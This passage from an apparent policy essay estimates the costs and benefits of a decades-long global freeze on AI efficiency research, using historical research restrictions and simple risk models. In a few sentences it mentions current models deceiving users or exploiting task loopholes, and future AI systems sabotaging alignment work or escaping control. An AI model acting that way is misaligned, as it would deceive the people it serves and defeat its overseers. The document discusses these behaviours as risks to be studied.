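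Relations between countries might take longer to recover. Chinese professional bodies responded to the NeurIPS sanctions policy by withdrawing travel funding, and some Chinese scientists refused to help organise peer review. Three weeks after NeurIPS reversed the policy, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the fallout continued.

The loss of training for new researchers would be the hardest to reverse. Experienced supervisors know much that never appears in papers, such as how to tell a bad idea from a good one with a bug in the code. Students learn this by working with them on new problems. A doctorate takes about five years, so a 20-year freeze would last about as long as four successive doctorates.

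If researchers' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career, half of those active at the start of a 20-year freeze would have retired by the end. AI is a young field, so the real share would probably be lower. Some skills would survive among people who built specialised models, and a small group could keep practising efficiency research if the regulator classed some of it as controlled. Students who turned to other subjects would do useful work there, but that wouldn't help restart the field. Most new students would have to learn from people in their fifties and sixties who had last done this research 20 years earlier.

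## What earlier restrictions on research cost

Governments and companies have restricted research before, and economists have measured how much work some of those restrictions prevented and how soon it resumed. They compare the restricted inventions or papers with similar ones that the restriction didn't cover, and check whether the two groups diverge once it begins or ends. They need this second group because a field might have grown or shrunk even without the restriction. The studies below mostly count citations, since a patent or paper that cites an earlier one usually builds on it or addresses a closely related problem.

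### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. The office then suspended the application, and applicants had no right of appeal. From 1941, anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. They covered 38% of radar patents filed between 1939 and 1945 and 29% of those on synthetic resins and rubber. Nearly all the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945.

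*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses that shared end date to study how secrecy affected later citations. Officials picked the more important inventions for secrecy, and later inventors cite those more often anyway, so a direct comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead. Because the orders ended together, one from 1940 could last five years, while one from 1945 lasted only months. Gross therefore measured the citation gap between secret patents and ordinary ones of the same type and year, and looked at how it changed with the filing date. He repeated the analysis for about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

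Longer secrecy led to fewer later inventions, at least outside the war effort. Among applicants without a government research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940, relative to ordinary patents of the same type and year. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. Government contractors' secret patents didn't show it either, possibly because contractors could get permission to share them with military suppliers.

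For later inventors, the loss was mostly a delay. Inventions filed three or four years later cited patents with short secrecy more than patents with long secrecy, but the difference then faded. Sales at the chemical company DuPont followed a similar course. Chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents were almost absent from its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference between these and other new terms was no longer significant.

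The orders had a longer effect on the firms that received them. For every extra 10% of a firm's wartime patents in a field that were ordered secret, the firm was 2.5 to 3 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in each five-year period up to 1960. Small firms and those without government contracts reacted most strongly. Some firms may have kept inventing but used trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks it is more likely that they cut research, because large firms would have been the ones to switch to trade secrets.

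Wartime secrecy was closer to the draft treaties' publication clause than to their research ban. A firm could keep working on its secret invention and offer it to the government, but a freeze would stop the work. Secrecy would also be a bigger change for machine learning researchers, many of whom post their results openly, than it was for industrial firms in 1940. Gross warns that a longer programme could have had very different effects. He also couldn't establish whether secrecy reduced invention overall, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

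### Federal limits on stem cell research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. Federal grants could pay only for work on cell lines that already existed, and mouse cells had contaminated most of those. Researchers could still use private or state money. The rule lasted about seven and a half years, until March 2009.

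In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the yearly citations, from the United States and from abroad, to 16 important papers on these cells published before the rule. They compared these with citations to 51 papers on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998. Few laboratories could easily move between the two subjects. If American researchers fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the general spread of science to other countries couldn't explain the difference.

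In 2002 and 2003, American work that built on the stem cell papers was 59% lower, relative to work in other countries, than the comparison predicted. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall averaged 29%, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

The fall had already reached 51% in 2001, even though the announcement came in August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration put stem cell grant proposals on hold. Researchers seem to have held back before they knew what the rule would be. AI researchers might do the same while waiting for a regulator to decide which research was legal.

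Researchers with money and contacts recovered first. After 2003, stem cell work at the top 25 American universities returned almost to the expected level, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard set up a separate institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) later found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, they counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. Scientists in the United States accounted for 34% of them, the same as their share of RNA interference research and more than their 29% share of other stem cell research.

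Both results can be right. Researchers published only 42 papers on these cells in the field's first five years, so even a severe early drop hardly affects the decade's total. Furman and colleagues also followed only work that cited the 16 original papers, while Vakili and colleagues counted the entire field. Together, the studies suggest that American science lagged for a few years and then caught up.

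Vakili and colleagues also identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where laws or strong social norms constrained research on embryonic stem cells regardless of who funded it. Those countries produced 11% of the papers on these cells, compared with 25% to 28% of the papers in the two comparison fields. Some of that gap may reflect scientists' own moral objections. Still, it suggests that legal bans, which would include a freeze on efficiency research, reduce research more, and for longer, than limits on funding do.

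### Access to engineered mice

A company can restrict research too, by controlling a tool that scientists need. In the 1990s, DuPont held the rights to two methods of engineering laboratory mice. One produced the Oncomouse, which carries an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, switches off a gene in a chosen organ. To use either kind of mouse legally, academics had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit sharing with colleagues and promise the company a cut of any resulting product. In 1998 and 1999, America's National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that removed these conditions for academic research.

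Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared citations to 130 papers that had introduced mice of these two kinds with citations to 2,041 papers on other mice, most of them made by a method whose patent the University of Utah never enforced. After a transition period of about two years, yearly citations to the papers on the newly accessible mice were 30% higher than the comparison predicted. By that measure, DuPont's conditions had kept use of the mice about 23% below what it would otherwise have been.

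The effect grew from 22% in the first three years after the transition to 43% later. This suggests that open access leads to new lines of work, which lead to others. If so, a long restriction would do more harm per year than a short one, and studies of brief restrictions are a poor guide to a freeze lasting decades.

Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%, while those by previous users rose by 13%, too little to distinguish from chance. The new papers also covered a wider range of topics. DuPont's conditions had therefore done the most harm to people who weren't already using the mice, many of whom may never have realized it. A freeze could similarly harm biologists or weather forecasters who would have borrowed a method from language research, as AlphaFold 2's developers did.

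The Oncomouse also provides some of the best evidence that unclear or contested rules deter scientists from work they could physically do. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that supplies research mice, had been offering Oncomice without a DuPont licence since the early 1990s, but anyone who used them risked a lawsuit. When the 1999 agreement removed that risk and simplified access, citations rose by 27%.

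Weaker control over research tools might discourage people from inventing new ones. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements. Neither version establishes how much science gained overall, because researchers put off by the licences were working on other projects in the meantime, some of them presumably worthwhile.

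### Psychedelic research after 1970

None of these restrictions lasted much longer than the stem cell rule. The control of psychedelic drugs is closest in length to a decades-long freeze. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychiatrists tested LSD as a treatment for conditions including alcoholism and anxiety in dying patients. The United States placed LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in its most restrictive legal category in 1970. A 1971 United Nations treaty extended similar controls to much of the world.

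Both laws still let scientists apply for a licence to do research, but they faced strict security rules and found few sponsors. By the late 1970s, trials in people had almost stopped. The psychiatrist Rick Strassman began a study of the psychedelic DMT at the University of New Mexico in 1990, and research revived more widely after Johns Hopkins University published a study of psilocybin in 2006. The near-halt therefore lasted about 15 to 30 years, depending on which event marks the revival, and it ended while the controls were still in force.

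Nobody knows how many trials the controls prevented, but older studies give some idea of what scientists might have followed up. In 2012, Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen pooled six randomised trials of LSD for alcoholism from the late 1960s and early 1970s, with 536 patients in total. Among patients who took LSD, 59% improved, compared with 38% of the others. The benefit was clear for about six months but not after a year. A result like that would normally have prompted a larger trial within a few years.

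Turning this into a cost requires several guesses. Suppose that the treatment worked as well as the pooled trials suggest, and that 10,000 people a year would have received it during a 20-year halt. The number of patients who missed out on an improvement would be

10,000 × 20 × (0.59 − 0.38) = 42,000

If the benefit lasted only six months, the loss would be much smaller than that number. If a larger trial had found no benefit, patients would have lost only the knowledge that the treatment didn't work. If doctors had adopted the treatment widely, the loss could have been many times greater.

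The effect of the law is also hard to separate from other changes in the field. A 1962 American law had already made drug trials more demanding, and Sandoz, the company that made LSD, stopped supplying it in 1965. Public opinion was also turning against the drug. No large group of countries remained unaffected, so economists have no comparison group like the foreign laboratories in the stem cell case. Other psychiatric drugs are a poor substitute because companies could patent new antidepressants and so had a stronger reason to pay for trials.

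A long freeze on AI research would leave the same gap in the evidence. The longer a worldwide restriction lasts, the less anyone can say about what the field would have produced without it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The recombinant DNA pause was much shorter and narrower. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or genes from cancer-causing viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

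Scientists largely complied, although no law required them to. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the postponed experiments could go ahead under safety rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. In 1976, NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines for the scientists it funded. It began to relax them a few years later, as experience suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared.

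The pause itself lasted about seven months and probably did little harm. By 1978, the company Genentech and its partners had produced human insulin in bacteria. The rules that followed hindered some researchers more than the pause did. A Harvard team competing to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-security British laboratory at Porton Down, where it discovered that it had cloned a rat gene by mistake. Genentech's group built its gene from synthetic DNA, which was subject to much lighter rules. A poorly placed exemption in an AI treaty could also affect who makes a discovery and how.

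Calls in 2026 for AI companies to slow down have revived interest in the Asilomar episode. Fountain's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) presents Asilomar as a solution to a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone else does. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cautions that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. In 1974, few companies had money at stake in recombinant DNA, and the laboratories able to do the work were few enough to agree quickly.

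The scientists also knew they were waiting for rules for handling bacteria safely, and they could write the first version in a few days of meetings. A freeze meant to last until someone can make superintelligence safe has no such timetable. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a brief, specific pause can do little harm, but it gives little guidance on how much would be lost by stopping a whole field for decades.

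### From national limits to a worldwide freeze

| Restriction | What it covered | Length | Where work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime secrecy | Disclosure of about 4% of American patents | Up to about 5 years | Inside the firm or for the government |
| Stem cell rule | Federal money for new cell lines | 7.5 years | With private or state money, or abroad |
| DuPont's conditions | Two kinds of engineered mouse | Most of the 1990s | With other mice, or under licence |
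| Psychedelic controls | A class of drugs in most countries | Near-halt of 15 to 30 years | In a few licensed laboratories |
| Recombinant DNA pause | A few kinds of experiment | 7 months | In the rest of the field |
| Proposed freeze | Efficiency research on general-purpose AI worldwide | Possibly decades | In exempt specialised fields or supervised research |

When one country restricts a field, scientists elsewhere can continue it, and everyone can read what they publish. Suppose that the restricting country does a share *q* of the world's work in a field, that the rule stops a fraction *r* of that work, and that other countries make up a fraction *m* of what it stops. Then

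loss to world science = *q* × *r* × (1 − *m*)

For stem cells, *q* was about 0.34. An *r* of 0.59, as in the worst years, would mean that the world lost about 20% of research in the field if other countries made up none of the difference, and 10% if they made up half. A rule with the same effect in every country would have caused a loss of 59%. On these figures, the loss from a national rule is between a sixth and a third of the loss from a global one.

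The true difference is probably larger, because American scientists recovered partly by working with people abroad. Almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, and Vakili and colleagues found that these partners came disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opening. The draft treaties' ban on cross-border help would prevent such collaboration. Donors stepped in at Harvard, but they couldn't do so under the treaties. If some countries refused to join, research could move there, but the freeze would offer less protection.

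Foreign laboratories also preserved research skills. In 2003, an American student who wanted to learn how to grow new stem cell lines could go to Israel, Singapore or Britain. A worldwide freeze on efficiency research would leave almost nowhere to learn, so the quick recovery from the stem cell rule is a poor guide to how fast efficiency research would restart.

Other features of these studies make the loss look too large. The 59% figure measures American research relative to research abroad, so a project that moved from Boston to London would lower one side and raise the other, even though science as a whole lost nothing. Researchers also moved to nearby subjects. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem cell research as the comparison group, American work on embryonic cells clearly lagged only in 2002 and 2003, perhaps because scientists could switch between the two. AI researchers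 might likewise move to specialised models under a freeze.

These corrections can't be combined into one reliable number. The measured cases suggest that restricted work falls sharply at first, often by a quarter to a half or more, and recovers within a few years when researchers have somewhere else to go. A global freeze would remove most of those alternatives, and only the psychedelic case gives any indication of what would happen without them.

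### Why these studies can't settle whether a freeze is worthwhile

A restriction can prevent a lot of research and still be a good idea. The studies of mice and stem cells measure missing citations, not whether the rules achieved their aims. DuPont wanted to earn money from its patents, and the stem cell rule was meant to avoid encouraging the destruction of embryos. Someone who believes that embryos have the same moral status as adults could accept every figure in Furman and colleagues' study and still support the rule.

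Gross examined part of the benefit of secrecy. New technical terms from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended, which suggests that the orders had kept information from spreading. He didn't estimate how much this helped the Allies, and without such an estimate nobody can say whether the secrecy was worth the lost inventions.

The case for an AI freeze depends on a serious risk of human extinction, which none of these fields carried. Scientists feared that recombinant DNA research would create new diseases, but experience after the pause suggested that they had overestimated the danger. An AI freeze could still be necessary even though some past restrictions turned out not to be. A study of lost mouse research can't show whether efficiency research would lead to a disaster, or how much a freeze would reduce the chance of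 one.

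## How much extinction risk a freeze would remove

Supporters of a freeze start by pointing out that efficiency gains weaken the compute cap. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> after ten years. A high-end gaming graphics card running at 50 trillion FLOP a second could do that much arithmetic in four days.

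Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest chip cluster inspectors must watch would also shrink to a third of its size each year. Inspectors can find data centres, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that measures against superintelligence would then have to become more onerous and would fail sooner.

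### How long a cap would last alone

Suppose that building superintelligence with today's methods would take *D* FLOP, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year. It would fit under the treaties' ceiling after

years = ln(*D* / 10<sup>24</sup>) / ln *a*

| Computation needed with today's methods | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10 years | 6 years | 4 years |
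| 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | 17 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 23 years | 15 years | 9 years |

Nobody knows *D*, or whether more computation would be enough. The requirement in the first row is less than ten times the computation used in the largest training runs so far. After a further three to seven years, the requirement would drop below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level under which developers need no permission. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also concludes that even a cap below the computation developers commonly use would not pause progress, because algorithms and data would keep improving.

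Governments could respond to steady efficiency gains by lowering the compute cap every year. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances, which might come with little warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth nearly two years of average progress, but they think this may be too low because the design also made it easier to use large amounts of computation effectively. An advance in fine-tuning or inference could be especially dangerous, since it might make models that people already have much more capable.

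The treaties' limits would be weakest against a new way of building AI that doesn't use deep learning. Scher and colleagues expect such methods to need far less computation, so a limit measured in FLOP might not constrain them at all.

### Expert estimates of the risk

Published estimates of the chance that advanced AI will kill everyone run from below 1% to near certainty. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put it at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI surpasses humans at all tasks, and the median answer was 5%. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said 20% that year. Dario Amodei has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which needn't mean extinction.

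Other forecasters give much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Yudkowsky and Soares, at the other extreme, are close to certain of extinction.

None of these figures is based on a record of similar events, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The forecasters answered different questions about different periods, and only some assumed that very capable AI would arrive. Skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to a question like this, and people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. The estimates are good evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously, but weak evidence for any particular number.

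Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk of extinction is intolerable, since governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. The same argument would apply at 1%. It supports doing something about superintelligence, but justifying a freeze requires a further argument, because a cap alone might remove most of the risk.

### What small projects gain from better algorithms

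Gundlach and colleagues found that small projects gain less from better algorithms than large ones do, whereas the erosion argument assumes that both gain equally. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For training runs of around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding other researchers' estimates for methods they hadn't tested. That is about 1.5-fold a year. If small projects continued at that rate, they would become 58 times more efficient in ten years, rather than 59,000 times.

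The difference arises mainly because a transformer's errors fall faster than an LSTM's as developers add computation, so a group with only a few chips gains less from using a transformer than a group with many.

Scale also matters for discovering methods. A technique that would greatly improve a large training run may have little effect on a small one, or even make it worse, so researchers could discard it without learning what it does at scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on computation may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If so, a cap on computation would already cause some of the slowdown that a freeze is meant to produce, and adding the freeze would remove less additional risk.

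However, the study's "small" runs are far smaller than a project would have to be to stay hidden. A run of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP is a ten-millionth of the treaties' lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The 16 H100 chips that the MIRI report allows outside monitored facilities could reach that threshold in about a week. The threshold is also close to the 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain. A hidden project could therefore benefit from most of the known large-scale methods, though it might miss future ones that help only at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

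Inventing a method can also take little compute. The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" took about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, or three and a half days on eight chips. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the methods behind the recent language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

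But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, as Scher also notes, and testing them at scale takes enough chips to attract attention. A small group working in secret could probably invent a promising method but would struggle to find out whether it worked at scale. A government with a hidden data centre could test it much more easily.

### Whether a new paradigm would need scale

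Supporters of a freeze can reply that Gundlach and colleagues studied only language models and only methods published by 2023. Their data don't show whether a different kind of learning algorithm would need large-scale computation. People learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, using a brain that runs on roughly 20 watts, which shows that far more efficient learning is physically possible. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects that once someone publishes such an algorithm, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence from scratch.

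This possibility is the best reason to add a freeze to a cap. Such research would also be the hardest to police, because it might need few chips, or none until late in the work. A freeze would therefore have to rely on deterrence, informants and the loss of funding.

A ban could still deter most research. Scher informally guesses that it would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. Without a freeze, progress at threefold a year would multiply efficiency by 3.5 billion over 20 years. If the logarithm of the yearly gain fell in proportion to effort, efficiency would instead multiply by between 1.2 and 9. If it fell only with the square root of effort, because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas, the multiple would be between 9 and about 1,000. Even a freeze that some researchers evaded would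 therefore greatly slow the rate at which steady efficiency gains would weaken the cap, but it would give less protection against a breakthrough by a single person.

### What the freeze adds to the cap

A treaty can reduce extinction risk only if the delay makes superintelligence safer when it does arrive. Let *u* be the chance that someone builds superintelligence during a 20-year treaty, *r* the chance that it then kills everyone, and *r*′ the chance that it does so if someone builds it later. If someone eventually builds it in any case,

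total risk = *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *r*′

and the further risk that the freeze removes, on top of the cap, is

(*u* with cap only − *u* with cap and freeze) × (*r* − *r*′)

If 20 years of work made superintelligence no safer, *r* and *r*′ would be equal and the treaty would only postpone the danger.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence within 20 years, no treaty | 50% | 80% | 95% |
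| With cap only | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| With cap and freeze | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance it kills everyone if built in that time (*r*) | 3% | 10% | 75% |
| Same chance if built later (*r*′) | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| Risk removed by the cap | 0.35 points | 2 points | 12.5 points |
| Further risk removed by the freeze | 0.05 points | 1.5 points | 25 points |

All the inputs are assumptions. In the low case, future methods need large training runs, so the cap holds well even without a freeze. In the middle case, the cap gradually erodes until it fails, and two decades of safety research halve the risk.

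The 75% in the high case comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same figure to model a pause between two rival countries, but as a scenario input, not an estimate. The figure refers to catastrophe or loss of control, which might not kill everyone.

The freeze's contribution varies 500-fold across the three cases. The middle case is a reasonable guess for someone who accepts the 10% estimate, but the evidence doesn't rule out either of the others. The freeze accounts for most of the reduction in risk only in the high case, where efficient methods would otherwise get around the cap within 20 years.

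### Why decades

Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, will be. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and they can't read its goals from its parameters. Current models still sometimes deceive users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only in more capable systems, by which point people might not be able to recover from a mistake.

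The restrictions would end only after alignment researchers had years of demonstrated success and broadly agreed on which methods work. Other possible conditions include controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop the technology. World leaders might also need years to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

Having AI do the alignment research would be faster. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work but think relying on it would be reckless. The first systems able to help might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones might sabotage the work or escape control.

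Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race", though it might not be enough. This weakens the case for committing to several decades at the outset. Suppose that five years of research lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 7%, and another 15 lowered it to 5%. The first five years of a 20-year freeze would provide 60% of the improvement, while the losses in medicine would fall mostly in the later years. Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a long halt in case alignment needs more work, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is acceptable.

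Some supporters of a long halt, including Yudkowsky, also hope that cognitively enhanced people could solve alignment. Scientists might raise intelligence by selecting or editing embryos. If the first such children were born in ten years and began research at 25, they would start 35 years from now.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, a reader argued that human enhancement was the main thing to do with the extra time. One of the scenario's writers thought it almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations (45 IQ points) within 30 years, and unlikely even within 60. A small group of enhanced people could appear sooner, but some of them might race to build superintelligence.

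A freeze could also delay enhancement by slowing biological AI. Models of DNA such as Evo 2 might help identify which genetic changes are useful and safe, but the treaties would hold back their successors. The delay would probably be modest. If the technique took 12 years to develop without better models, and those models would have made research 20% faster, the freeze would delay it by two years. Today's methods of predicting traits from genes are limited mainly by how many people's DNA researchers can study, and children would take just as long to grow up with better AI.

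### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a different way to buy time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, let AI reach the level of top human experts in 2035, and pause there until 2040. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing. The AI Futures Project presents this plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

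Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, says the two countries would enforce the deal without trusting each other by moving nearly all AI chips to data centres that both could inspect. During the pause, millions of expert-level AI systems would work on alignment and other problems. Safety would depend on confining and watching these systems, since developers might not yet know whether the systems' goals were safe.

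Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A's first two principles are buying time and "total research transparency". The transparency rule would require companies to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but trained parameters and some data would stay inside the data centres. Governments could still ban particular methods, and would try to make most progress come from extra computation. Plan A would therefore preserve open publication and many of the benefits of AI for science, unlike the MIRI treaty, but would leave more of the risk from highly capable systems than the treaty would.

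The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that publication would itself discourage efficiency research. A company that found a better algorithm would have to share it with competitors immediately, so it would have less reason to look for one. Publication would also let independent experts check whether a company's safety claims were true. Without it, regulators would depend on advice from employees of the companies they regulate.

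Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this from experience. Its author works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For months, only a small team at METR could discuss all the evidence from a recent review of AI companies, because the companies had the right to redact it. When others saw it, they raised many considerations the team had missed. But the author calls full transparency "a very tall order", since it would destroy valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China.

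The main objection is that publication would spread dangerous methods. In one example from *AI 2040*, researchers get close to an AI that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. Everyone sees the breakthrough, including any secret projects, and *AI 2040* calls it "a huge gift" to those projects.

The plan's rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak with full publication, 47% if auditors released filtered reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centres. The plan acknowledges that these figures do not come from security experts. It still favours publication, because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects.

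A critic in the online discussion wanted legal penalties for researchers who share advances with each other, arguing that once an efficient recipe for superintelligence is public, it would almost certainly be too late to prevent disaster. Someone replied that secrecy might not save the deal either, because if American and Chinese inspectors both learned the recipe, each government could secretly use it. A freeze is meant to avoid this problem by preventing the discovery.

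The AI Futures Project also describes a shutdown option, Plan S, which one of its writers says "might even be better than Plan A". A contributor to the scenario prefers a third approach, which would tightly restrict the supply of computation but let algorithm research continue. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If he is right, a freeze would remove little additional risk in its first two decades, and most of the benefits lost to it would be lost without reducing risk.

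### Risks that a freeze could create

If a treaty collapsed, developers could catch up quickly. Companies would still have the data centres that trained today's largest models, because they would be using them to run existing systems. They could immediately return to training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 100 times the ceiling. At the recent rate of growth, an increase of that size would take nearly three years. Chips made during the freeze and ideas researchers had kept to themselves could make the jump bigger. Safety researchers would have little time to study each new level of capability before the next arrived.

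Governments could avoid this by ending the treaty gradually. If they raised the ceiling threefold a year, for instance, it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes conditions for raising such a limit, but notes that most work has focused on imposing restrictions, with little attention to ending them.

A treaty might not last long enough for an orderly exit. Astral Codex Ten calls collapse the biggest danger of moving too slowly, and notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. A freeze with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have a 54% chance of lasting 20 years.

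Cheating may also become easier as a pause goes on. Gan models a country six months behind the leader and assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years, it would need less than six months. The leader would have to spend more on monitoring to leave itself time to respond, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring would cost more than cooperation was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months, far short of Plan A's five-year pause.

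Those dates depend on assumed values and would be later under the MIRI draft, which could cap chip production. The mechanism is more informative than the dates and partly supports a freeze. Better algorithms would speed up a cheating country's progress just as extra chips would, so stopping efficiency research could help a pause last longer.

A freeze could also leave people less prepared for other catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten notes that a long delay gives nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more time to happen before advanced AI can help prevent it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, which is 0.67% over 20 years if the risk is spread evenly. If the blocked research would have prevented a fifth of that risk, the freeze would add 0.13 percentage points. That is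 about a tenth of the risk the freeze removes in the middle case, but more than it removes in the low case.

But slower AI would also hinder attackers. The same biological models can help design both vaccines and pathogens, and Scher and colleagues expect some new weapons to be much easier to use than to defend against. A freeze could therefore raise or lower the pandemic risk.

A freeze might also hinder alignment research. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but they couldn't observe the new problems that emerge as systems become more capable. They might also need permission to test a safer architecture if it was more efficient. If those limits kept *r*′ close to *r*, even a freeze that everyone obeyed would remove little of the long-run danger.

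## Weighing the forgone benefits against the risk

A freeze would slow medical progress, so more people would die of disease, while extinction would kill everyone. The simplest way to compare the two is to count deaths among people now alive. This follows the person-affecting view in ethics, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people and gives no weight to people who may never be born.

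### A break-even rule

Suppose a freeze lasts *T* years, lowers the chance of extinction by *R*, and fails to avert *M* deaths a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, it saves more lives than it costs if

*R* × 8.2 billion > *M* × *T*

In the middle case for medicine, *M* reaches 600,000 after 20 years. At that rate, a 30-year freeze would result in 18 million additional deaths, so it would have to lower extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points to break even. If AI would otherwise have sped up medicine tenfold, *M* could be 30 million. The same freeze would then result in 900 million additional deaths and have to lower the risk by 11 percentage points.

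The middle estimate is that a 20-year freeze would remove 1.5 percentage points more risk than a compute cap would. By this rule, a freeze looks clearly worthwhile if the lower death toll is right and clearly harmful if the higher one is.

### Life-years, timing and small chances

Extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person, but the patients whom better medicine saves are mostly older. If each of them gained ten years, the lower break-even figure would fall to about 0.05 points. The higher figure would stay at 11 points. It implies something close to a cure for ageing, so anyone saved that way might live for centuries, but so might anyone who escaped extinction and received the cure after the freeze, and the long lifespans cancel out.

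The rule also assumes a constant loss that stops when the freeze ends. In reality, the loss would build up slowly, and medicine would still be behind afterwards. The estimates for medicine assumed that each year of ordinary progress lowers yearly deaths by 0.5%, or 300,000. If the gap takes as long to close as it took to open, then

deaths not averted = 300,000 × *s* × *T*<sup>2</sup>

where *s* is the extra speed that the freeze takes away from medical innovation. The time that research needs to reach patients postpones these deaths but doesn't change their number. With *s* at 20%, as in the middle case, a 30-year freeze costs 54 million lives and breaks even at about 0.7 points. Most of those people are alive today, because nearly everyone who will die of old age in the next 60 years has already been born.

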